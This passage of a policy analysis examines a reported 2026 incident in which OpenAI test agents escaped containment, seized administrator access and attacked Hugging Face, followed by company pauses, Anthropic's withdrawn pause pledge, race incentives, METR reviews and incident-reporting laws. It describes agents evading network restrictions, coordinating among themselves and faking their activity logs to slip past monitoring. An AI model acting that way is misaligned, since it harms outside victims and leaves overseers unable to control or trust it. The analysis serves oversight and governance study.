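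Error explains more of what followed, particularly after 5 July. By then responders knew that agents in a test had gained administrator access to an internal service, which was direct evidence against the belief that the tests were contained. Staff fixed the weakness they had found, removed some exposed credentials, and restarted the tests two days later. They had not established whether the environment could contain models this capable, and the models got out again on 8 July.

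Patching a known hole resembles Merton's error of habit. It is the normal response to a security problem and usually works, but it works less well when the intruder is still there and very good at finding other holes.

Immediate interest may have contributed too. Stopping the tests would have delayed research, and OpenAI admitted that the controls it adopted after the incident slowed research. But there is no published evidence that a deadline influenced the decision to resume on 7 July, and two days may have seemed long enough to people who thought they had fixed the problem.

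### Were the early signals really so clear?

When OpenAI examined millions of records of its models' behaviour after the intrusion, it knew what had happened and could search for signs that pointed to it. Staff in June had to judge each alert as it came, without knowing which ones would matter. OpenAI seems to have been undecided about how much blame remains given that difficulty. On 26 August it wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, and in the accompanying blog post that they "should have".

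The 27 June alert is the easiest to overrate in hindsight, because it came from a hacking test, where activity that looks like hacking is expected. But responders also found that the agents were using an internal service in ways nobody had intended. To judge the on-call staff fairly, we would need to know how many similar alerts had been false alarms, and OpenAI's report doesn't include that number.

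Still, an alert can justify pausing a test even if it isn't a clear sign of disaster. Suppose stopping a test costs $100,000 in lost time and a breach of another company costs $50 million. Stopping is worthwhile if more than one such alert in 500 leads to a breach. Even if staff thought on 27 June that a breach was very unlikely, they could still have been wrong to let the test run.

The other two signals depend less on hindsight. An agent that reaches the internet without permission, or takes control of a service outside its task, has already shown that the barrier has a hole. Merton's objection to "if we had known enough" does not apply, because the missing fact is easy to name and some of OpenAI's staff had known it since late May. Agents had been communicating with one another, and the leaders who responded to the outage in July did not grasp this or why it mattered. More monitoring would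 not have solved that problem unless somebody had passed the results on.

Most of what outsiders know about these weeks comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, published their own analysis, but Forlini reports that OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. All three early signals came before that. The security company CrowdStrike helped check the main findings, but as an adviser to OpenAI's own investigation. An independent review of May and June could show whether the signals looked alarming to the people who received them, if it covered what they wrote to one another before anybody knew about the Hugging Face intrusion.

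### The pauses

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and that its largest planned training run remained on hold. It now required monitoring for all tests and reinforcement learning in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol could use tools. If staff received an alert of the most serious kind and could not show within 30 minutes that it was false, they were expected to pause the work.

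The intrusion was only one reason for this. On 7 August, OpenAI had decided that Astra, a different model in development, might have Critical hacking ability. It said Astra had no part in the attack on Hugging Face. The existing policy already required safeguards during development for a Critical model, so OpenAI would probably have had to make some of these changes anyway.

The new arrangements were soon tested when, on 20 September, an agent in a training run got round its network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the run did not stop until 2.5 hours after that. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the kill switch had failed. Detection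 had improved from days to minutes, and stopping the model was now the slow part. If the alert was of the most serious kind, the run continued about two hours longer than OpenAI's rule allowed.

That delay could have been harmful in July. On 19 July, about five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first steps to stop the tests. In that time, the agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

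OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October while it investigated and added two independent blocks. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company expects to pause again as new problems emerge. It also reports that lawmakers and technical experts were pressing AI companies to slow down, so the pauses are weak evidence of what OpenAI would do without that pressure.

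### Stages before release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to customers. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. During research OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring. Staff use is much riskier, because the model can then reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. Outside experts also test the most capable models before release.

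This extends staging to the period before release, but the research stage restricts what the model can access rather than who can use it, as ordinary staging does. In both cases, the company is supposed to learn from how the model behaves under the restrictions before loosening them.

The reviews between stages would not have prevented the July intrusion, however. The prototype was still in research and OpenAI had no plan to release it, so it might never have reached the pre-release review. Protection during the research stage depends on containment, monitoring and people willing to stop a test. OpenAI has built a central control that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This control would have helped in September, but it would have made no difference on 27 June because staff had decided not to give the order.

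The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, partly because they increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

Requiring developers to argue in writing that their work is safe would address the July error more directly. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". The guidelines are about training, whereas the models that broke into Hugging Face were being tested, so the requirement should also cover evaluations.

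The September incident shows how writing the argument down can help. OpenAI's safety case for that run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The first assumption was false and the second was true, so OpenAI knew which part of its argument to repair. Writing an assumption down doesn't make it correct, and the same people may be overconfident on paper too. But if staff had written on 7 July that the tests could resume because the models could no longer get out, a reviewer could have asked for their evidence.

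The reviewer would still have worked for OpenAI. An internal group of company leaders may examine decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Under the new disclosure policy, any employee can also propose that the company publish an incident, and the internal group settles any disagreement. These arrangements give a team like the one that noticed the problem in late May a better chance of being heard. They do not give anyone outside the company the power to stop a test, even though the July intrusion harmed outsiders.

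## Promises to pause at Anthropic and OpenAI: waiting under competition

After the Hugging Face intrusion, nobody outside OpenAI had the power to stop its tests. A company can partly compensate for the lack of outside control by promising in advance to pause if its safeguards fall behind. Anthropic made such a promise in 2023 but withdrew it in February 2026, arguing that pausing while competitors continued could make the world less safe. That November, it delayed training its next model even though it was no longer committed to pausing.

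### The promise and its withdrawal

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It listed levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards that each level required. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research institute GovAI, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, in which Anthropic said its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models". Many readers took this as a promise, despite the word "implicitly".

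In October 2024 Anthropic kept its commitment to pause but stopped specifying in advance which tests would trigger a pause. Staff would instead argue case by case that a model was far enough from being dangerous. The company had a fair reason for the change, since fixed tests can miss new risks or be stricter than necessary, but the change also gave it more room to adjust the standard to suit the result.

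Anthropic dropped the promise to pause in the third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. It described a collective action problem, in which the danger depends on what all developers do. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused and the others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. It therefore separated the measures it would take regardless of its rivals from those it thought the whole industry should take, and declined to promise that it would take the industry-wide measures alone. It also promised to publish safety goals, which it called "not hard commitments", and regular reports on its models' risks.

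Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. It gave up the promise because it expected keeping it to become a disadvantage, which is also when the promise would have begun to matter. Semafor reports that a board member objected to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew the Sirens would change his mind, and Elster made the story a standard illustration of why people bind themselves. The ropes were useful only because Ulysses could not undo them when he wanted to. The analogy omits competition, however, since Ulysses did not risk falling behind a rival by binding himself.

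Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and he asked why anyone else should make a promise that Anthropic couldn't. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, so it did not break a rule. But other people can't rely much on a promise that its maker can withdraw when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic's own list of versions shows three more revisions by the end of May.

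The harshest criticism came on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. In *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a coalition wrote that the company warns of AI that improves itself "yet races to build it first", that it had "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and that it "is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, led the effort and counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*. They included Connor Leahy, who as a student decided in 2019 not to publish his copy of GPT-2, and Gretchen Krueger, who had said that the harm from engagement-driven chatbots was foreseen.

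The word "quietly" is unfair to at least the February revision, which Anthropic (2026) announced in a public post on the day it took effect. The signatories also disagree deeply. Some want AI development stopped, others want it to go faster, and a few run companies in the same industry. Their number is good evidence that many people distrust Anthropic, but weaker evidence for any particular account of what it should have done.

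### Two clauses about rivals

Ten months earlier, in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI had said it could lower its own requirements if another developer released a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

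In an appendix on competitors in its 2026 policy, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case for safety, it will delay until its own precautions match theirs. If it has a clear lead, it will delay for as long as it believes the lead is significant.

If each of four rivals independently has a 70 per cent chance of keeping strong safeguards, all four will do so only 24 per cent of the time. Anthropic's promise to match them applies at most that often. At least one rival falls short the other 76 per cent of the time, and OpenAI may then consider relaxing its own safeguards. With many rivals, both clauses will usually leave the companies free to go ahead.

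OpenAI's conditions are stricter than they first appear, especially the duty to announce the change, because the announcement would be embarrassing. The condition about overall risk is weaker. If five developers relaxed their safeguards in turn, and each added one percentage point to a 10 per cent risk of disaster, together they would raise the risk by half, though each could honestly call its own addition small.

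### When both companies see the harm coming

Merton's immediate interest, in which people do not consider further results, fits these policies badly, because the people who wrote them discuss catastrophe on nearly every page. It may better describe the staff who chose a version of GPT-4o partly by how often users came back, and who may have lost sight of its other effects on those users.

Suppose companies A and B each have a new model that needs three more months of work on its safeguards. Customers will spend $100 million in all. If the companies release together, now or later, each earns $50 million. If only one releases early, it earns $90 million and the other earns $10 million. Each early release causes $200 million of expected harm. Each company bears a tenth of that, $20 million, whichever company caused it, because lost trust and hasty new rules hurt the whole industry.

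| Results in $ million | B waits | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A 50, B 50 | A −10, B 70 |
| A releases early | A 70, B −10 | A 10, B 10 |

A does better by releasing early whether B waits (70 against 50) or releases early (10 against −10). The same is true for B, so both release early and get 10 each, although each would have had 50 if both had waited. People outside the two companies bear $320 million of expected harm.

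Both companies know all of this. Each has taken its own share of the harm into account, so a better forecast would change nothing. Boudon's account, in which sensible individual choices add up to a result that nobody wanted, explains the outcome much better than immediate interest does. It doesn't fit perfectly, because Boudon's effects, as Favre summarizes them, are unforeseen as well as unintended. The companies foresee this outcome, so in de Zwart's terms it is unintended but not unanticipated.

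The two explanations also predict different behaviour. A company that has not thought about the consequences has no reason to want a rule against early release. The companies in the example would each gain $40 million from a rule that binds both, so we would expect them to ask for one while continuing to race. Anthropic does roughly this. In its 2026 policy, it says that third parties should probably decide whether each developer's case for safety is adequate. This behaviour could also have a less flattering motive, since an established company may welcome rules that burden smaller rivals.

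Small changes to the numbers reverse the outcome. Releasing early is always worth $20 million more than waiting, so any penalty above $20 million makes both companies wait, even though that amount is only a tenth of the harm each release causes. A company would also wait without any law if doing so gained it more than $20 million from admiring recruits, customers or investors.

A conditional promise can also help. Suppose A commits to waiting unless it finds out in time that B is about to release early, in which case A will release early too. Releasing early then gets B 10 if A finds out and 70 if it doesn't. B does better by waiting as long as A's chance of finding out is above one in three, so the companies don't need perfect knowledge of each other. But A is deterring B by threatening to be careless too, and if the threat fails, the public suffers from two early releases.

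### Must careful companies stay in front?

Anthropic's leaders give another reason for not stopping, closer to what Merton called basic values. They believe powerful AI is coming regardless and that the world is safer if cautious people help build it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the strategy a "Race to the Top". Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some recruits choose the company because of it, and Amodei asks them to explain this to the employers they turned down. Those employers then become "much more interested" in the practice.

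Rivals who copy a safety practice to win recruits make their models safer without aiming to. Amodei compares this to Adam Smith's invisible hand, which was also one of Merton's examples. Some evidence beyond Amodei's anecdote supports this effect. Other developers published safety frameworks after Anthropic's first one, and GovAI notes that such frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

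Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company racing to the front pushes others to race for the front as well as for the top. That trade-off is bad if even the best company's safety practices are inadequate, and he thinks they are. He also suspects that some recruits mention the admired practice to fit in, so rivals may overestimate its appeal. Amodei concedes in his essay that the strategy works better for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the field.

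In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Roger Dearnaley illustrates Anthropic's view with numbers. If things have about an 80 per cent chance of going well when Anthropic builds the most advanced AI, but only 60 per cent when a rival does, stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely.

The argument is valid, but it leaves out Anthropic's effects on its rivals' speed and caution. Anthropic could also stay in the race and lose. If it has a 40 per cent chance of getting there first, staying gives a 68 per cent chance of a good outcome (0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 60), only 8 points better than leaving. Leaving would be better if it slowed the rivals enough to raise their odds of a good outcome from 60 to more than 68 per cent. Amodei could answer that Anthropic's example makes its rivals more cautious. If that raises their odds to 65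 per cent while Anthropic is in the race, staying gives 71 per cent, and leaving would have to raise their odds from 60 per cent by more than 11 points to be better. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether Anthropic affects its rivals' caution more than their speed, and nobody has measured either effect.

People who act on a basic value in Merton's sense do not weigh the results. Amodei does weigh them, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. But Anthropic has not said what would lead it to believe this, such as a test result, an accident or a failed safety method. Until it does, outsiders can't easily tell whether its belief that AI can be built safely rests on evidence or would persist regardless of it. That belief also suits the company, which raised $81 billion from investors in November, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic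 delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

The history resembles the pattern that Merton took from Weber, in which acting on a value leads people to give it up. Anthropic's founders set out to build AI carefully, which helped make the company a leader. As a leader with close rivals, it decided it would lose too much by keeping its promise to pause. Competition alone explains the same facts, so the resemblance is suggestive at best.

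### The delays of November 2026

On 30 November Amodei announced several kinds of waiting, which some news reports conflated. Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic wanted time to better protect the model's weights and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and it would last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

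Separately, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not good enough. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes this wait as experimental.

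The training delay is very close to what the 2023 policy had promised. Anthropic decided that its safeguards were not good enough for the next model, so it waited. But this delay was voluntary, and Anthropic could decide differently in January without breaking a promise.

It is also the best evidence so far against the prediction that companies with an immediate interest in a launch will not choose to delay it. Anthropic had no binding commitment to delay, but it was under considerable outside pressure, which weakens the evidence. Protesters had gathered outside its offices on the day its shares began trading, the coalition's statement was 12 days old, and a new Congress interested in regulating AI was about to take office.

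The delay may not have cost Anthropic anything. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares rose by roughly 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement. At the share sale's $1.5 trillion valuation, that is about $105 billion, more than the company had just raised. Investors may have decided that caution was good for business, which would be the reward for waiting that the two-company example lacked. But the rise may have had other causes, such as rumours that weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption.

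Another reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the pause was real, since Anthropic might have just finished a round of pretraining and been about to use its computers for later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out from the essay, but evaluators inside the company could if they were allowed to compare the training schedule before and after the decision. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic has given such evaluators, including METR, "employee-like access".

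Even a genuine six-week delay may postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 5 to 7 per cent of its length, according to a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, the effect is small because research continues during the delay. Lifland (2026), who reports the estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks it is slightly low.

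The 14-day wait has a larger effect in the same forecasting model. If Anthropic keeps waiting as AI increasingly speeds up its own development, full automation of AI research comes about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The delay can exceed 14 days because the wait recurs with each new AI model. These figures are medians of wide distributions, and the forecasters want AI research paused as soon as possible, so they were likely to consider six weeks too short.

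Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He may be right, since a company could lose much of its lead in that time. But the delay may hardly change when the technology arrives, because rivals carry on. Postponing dangerous abilities was not the main purpose, though. A pause also gives the company six more weeks to protect its model weights, which helps as long as thieves do not improve as quickly as its security.

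### What METR could read and the public could not

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's published assessments of its own risks. In May, METR (2026) examined the conclusion in Anthropic's February report that AI taking over research posed a very low risk of catastrophe. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that had appeared since the report. It thought the report itself did not support the conclusion. Anthropic had surveyed its staff and counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely.

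By November that possibility had become the main question. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates research, roughly by doubling the rate of progress. Anthropic's public report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than double. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was just below 2x, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that an overall speed-up above 2x seemed plausible. Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97x.

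In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic was privately less confident than it sounded, and nobody could have discovered this from the public report alone.

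A companion study shows why the threshold is hard to apply. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of a standard ability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When they included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. With a threshold of two, a company and its critics can therefore each find a respectable estimate on the side they prefer.

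Much of the evidence that would help settle the question is secret. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence its evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that the removed material included METR's reasons for thinking that automation is the main cause of the continuing speed-up. Readers therefore cannot check how METR reached its conclusions.

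The company has a good reason for the deletions, because publishing methods for faster AI research would defeat the purpose of slowing down. But a company that wanted to protect a commercial advantage would give the same reason, and here it would need to delete the same text. A second reader with different interests, such as a government agency or another evaluator, could examine the full text without publishing it.

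The terms of access matter too. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of a lighter review in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But readers learn about a veto only when the company does not use it. The terms in November were better, because METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made deletions and whether METR's findings depended on them.

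On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. METR's work may have influenced this statement, but Anthropic had told investors before METR published that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, so it would probably have reached the same conclusion anyway.

### Moving the decision elsewhere

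If competition is the main obstacle to waiting, the obvious remedy is for companies to wait together. On the same day as Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only as safeguards improve. They suggested measuring this with perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan offered to cooperate but replied on 4 December that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. If companies held perplexity steady and improved their models by other means, it would stop being a useful measure of capability, much as thumbs-up ratings stopped being a useful measure of quality for GPT-4o.

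Agreements between competitors also raise an antitrust problem. In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. The objection is worth taking seriously because, in the two-company example, agreeing to wait makes each company $40 million better off while customers go without a better product for three months. A judge who saw only the profits could not tell whether the agreement was a safety pact or a cartel.

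Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver that would allow safety talks. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. In that guidance, regulators could distinguish sharing evidence about a danger, which leaves each company free to compete, from agreeing on a common release date. Companies can also avoid the antitrust problem by asking for a law, since American courts generally protect competitors who lobby together.

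Amodei's proposed law would require companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. A legal wait puts each company at less of a disadvantage than a voluntary one, because its domestic rivals have to wait too. The AI Futures Project estimates that the wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese developers did not slow down at all, a delay of 3.5 to 5 months would use up between about 30 and 80 per cent of that lead. Lifland therefore thinks that the years-long slowdown he considers necessary requires an agreement with China. Amodei also wants cooperation with China, but has more confidence in what American companies and lawmakers can do.

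Amodei and Lifland also disagree about what the law should limit. Amodei prefers to block the training or use of models that reach certain abilities without matching safeguards, partly because this rewards companies for making better safeguards. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. METR's difficulty with the factor of two supports Lifland's approach, since officials can count chips or days more easily than they can decide whether progress has doubled. But a cap treats careful and careless companies alike, and a company could respond by getting more out of each chip.

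Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals in Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December.

| Proposal | Distinctive feature | Likely effect on a company tempted not to wait |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards | Depends on how readily the regulator blocks models |
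| MONITOR Act | Approval before release of an advanced model | Strong at release, but may miss harm during testing |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended harm to others, and possible limits on the growth of abilities | Raises the cost of going early and the chance of discovery |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what the two-company example calls for. In that example, liability alone would be enough if an early release cost the company responsible another $20 million. But the damage from a real disaster can exceed anything a company could pay, and a company that expects to be bankrupt either way has little reason to fear larger damages. Both Amodei and Mowshowitz want to keep liability and add regulation. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in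 the middle of 2028. At the pace METR estimates for Anthropic, those 18 months would produce roughly as much progress as three years did before.

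## Incident-reporting laws in California, New York and the European Union

Congress had passed none of those bills by early December 2026, but the law already requires some developers to report incidents. The European Union's requirement took effect in August 2025 and California's in January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. As of July 2025, only China and the EU required such reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California and New York share a definition of an incident that is quite different from the EU's. California's law probably did not cover the Hugging Face intrusion.

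### Who must report what

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident", three of which involve harm that has already happened. These three are theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that causes death or injury; loss of control of a model that causes death or injury; and harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a single incident, such as a cyberattack without human oversight, in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion of damage. The fourth kind, which developers must report even if no one has been harmed, is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that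 demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law use the same definition. But New York gives developers 72 hours to report instead of California's 15 days, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers report to New York's Department of Financial Services, which can also write more detailed rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

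The EU AI Act covers providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. These providers must report serious incidents "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). An incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI signed in 2025, sets fixed deadlines, including two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to health or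 property.

| | California | New York | EU, with the code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations | Frontier developers, defined much as in California | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| What counts | Four kinds of incident, three of which require actual harm | Same as California | Death, or serious harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment |
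| Deadline | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Who sees the report | Office of Emergency Services, which may pass it to other authorities | Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
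| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Duty since 2 August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026 |

New York's original bill allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to the privacy association IAPP. The governor's office announced lower maximums in December 2025. California's fine applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. On a literal reading, a smaller company that trains a frontier model must report incidents, but the attorney general cannot fine it under this law for failing to do so.

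### Was the Hugging Face intrusion reportable?

The incident probably was not reportable in California, although no court has ruled on this. Nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception category could apply. Writing in July, Arnold and Llerena thought the models might have deceived OpenAI, but the public did not yet know whether the models had tried to hide their actions. They thought the exception for tests arguably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed this test to bring out hacking, not deception. Given the limited damage, they thought the category's hardest condition to meet would be a materially higher catastrophic risk.

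Later evidence makes the case for a duty to report somewhat stronger. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, METR found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks a lot like deceiving a developer to get round its monitoring. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also mentions cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and OpenAI's models did both. A company that has just seen this happen has arguably learned that a catastrophe is more likely than it thought.

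That is an interpretation, and state officials reached the opposite conclusion. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, of California's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold". According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. This reading of the exception is broader than Arnold and Llerena's.

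If the duty had applied, California's 15-day reporting period would probably have run from 20 July, when OpenAI found evidence linking its models to the attack, until 4 August. New York's 72-hour period would have ended on 23 July. OpenAI made a public statement on 21 July, before either deadline. But a strict official might count from 5 July, when staff discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service, which would have made California's deadline 20 July. Under SB 53, the period starts upon "discovering the critical safety incident", but the law doesn't specify how much a company must understand before it has discovered one.

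Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the intrusion was reportable in the EU but that future ones may not be. A Commission official said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the AI Office about their incidents before the public knew (*EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*). It is not clear whether OpenAI filed a formal serious-incident report for the intrusion.

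Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies at all. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. GPT-5.6 Sol already had about 20 customers when the attack began, but the prototype that did most of the damage had none. On one reading, the AI Office has authority over the intrusion only because OpenAI happened to be testing Sol alongside the prototype. Even that authority is doubtful, since a preview for 20 customers may not count as putting a model on the European market.

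### Would the GPT-4o update have been reportable?

OpenAI released the update in April 2025, before any of these reporting duties applied. Even if the American definition had been in force, it almost certainly would not have covered the update. The New York Times found three people who died after crises involving ChatGPT, but their deaths were not a single incident of the kind the definition describes. The update could plausibly have qualified only as a "loss of control" causing death, and SB 53 doesn't define "loss of control". It is hard to argue that OpenAI had lost control of a model it could withdraw in about a day.

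The EU's definition fits better because one death or serious illness is enough and the link to the AI system can be indirect. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) covers high-risk AI systems, which fall under another part of the Act, but it interprets the same definition. In one reportable example from the guidance, described by the law firm Latham & Watkins, an AI system analyses a patient's condition wrongly and the patient is harmed only after a later clinical decision. By the same logic, if a user had stopped taking medication because ChatGPT praised the decision, and had become seriously ill, OpenAI would probably have had to report it.

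However, OpenAI could only have reported an illness that it knew about, and in April 2025 its investigators were not yet searching conversations for psychological distress. It would not have had to report flattery alone, even though the flattery reached hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI still published a detailed explanation within about a week. Other developers would have learned much less from a legal report on one user's illness about why the A/B test had failed.

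### What the authorities have received

California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised summary of incidents every year from 1 January 2027. The public does not yet know whether the office has received any reports from developers. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". The definition of an incident is so narrow that developers could also comply fully and have nothing to report.

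The European Commission has confirmed one report, which OpenAI filed after its agents took over a German wiki (Hennis, 2026, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*). The Commission did not give the report's date or the article of the Act under which OpenAI filed it. Hennis doubts that the Act required a report, since nobody was hurt and no critical infrastructure failed. Yet OpenAI filed no formal report on a different incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company (Euractiv, *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Without the Commission's reasoning, outsiders cannot tell which incidents it thinks companies must report.

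The AI Office prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues", according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). By October it had decided that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered about their hacking incidents were insufficient, and it sent both companies requests for information (Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026)). Staffing may limit the office's work. The unit responsible had 36 people when its powers began in August, according to The Next Web, although the EU was adding 38 more to the office.

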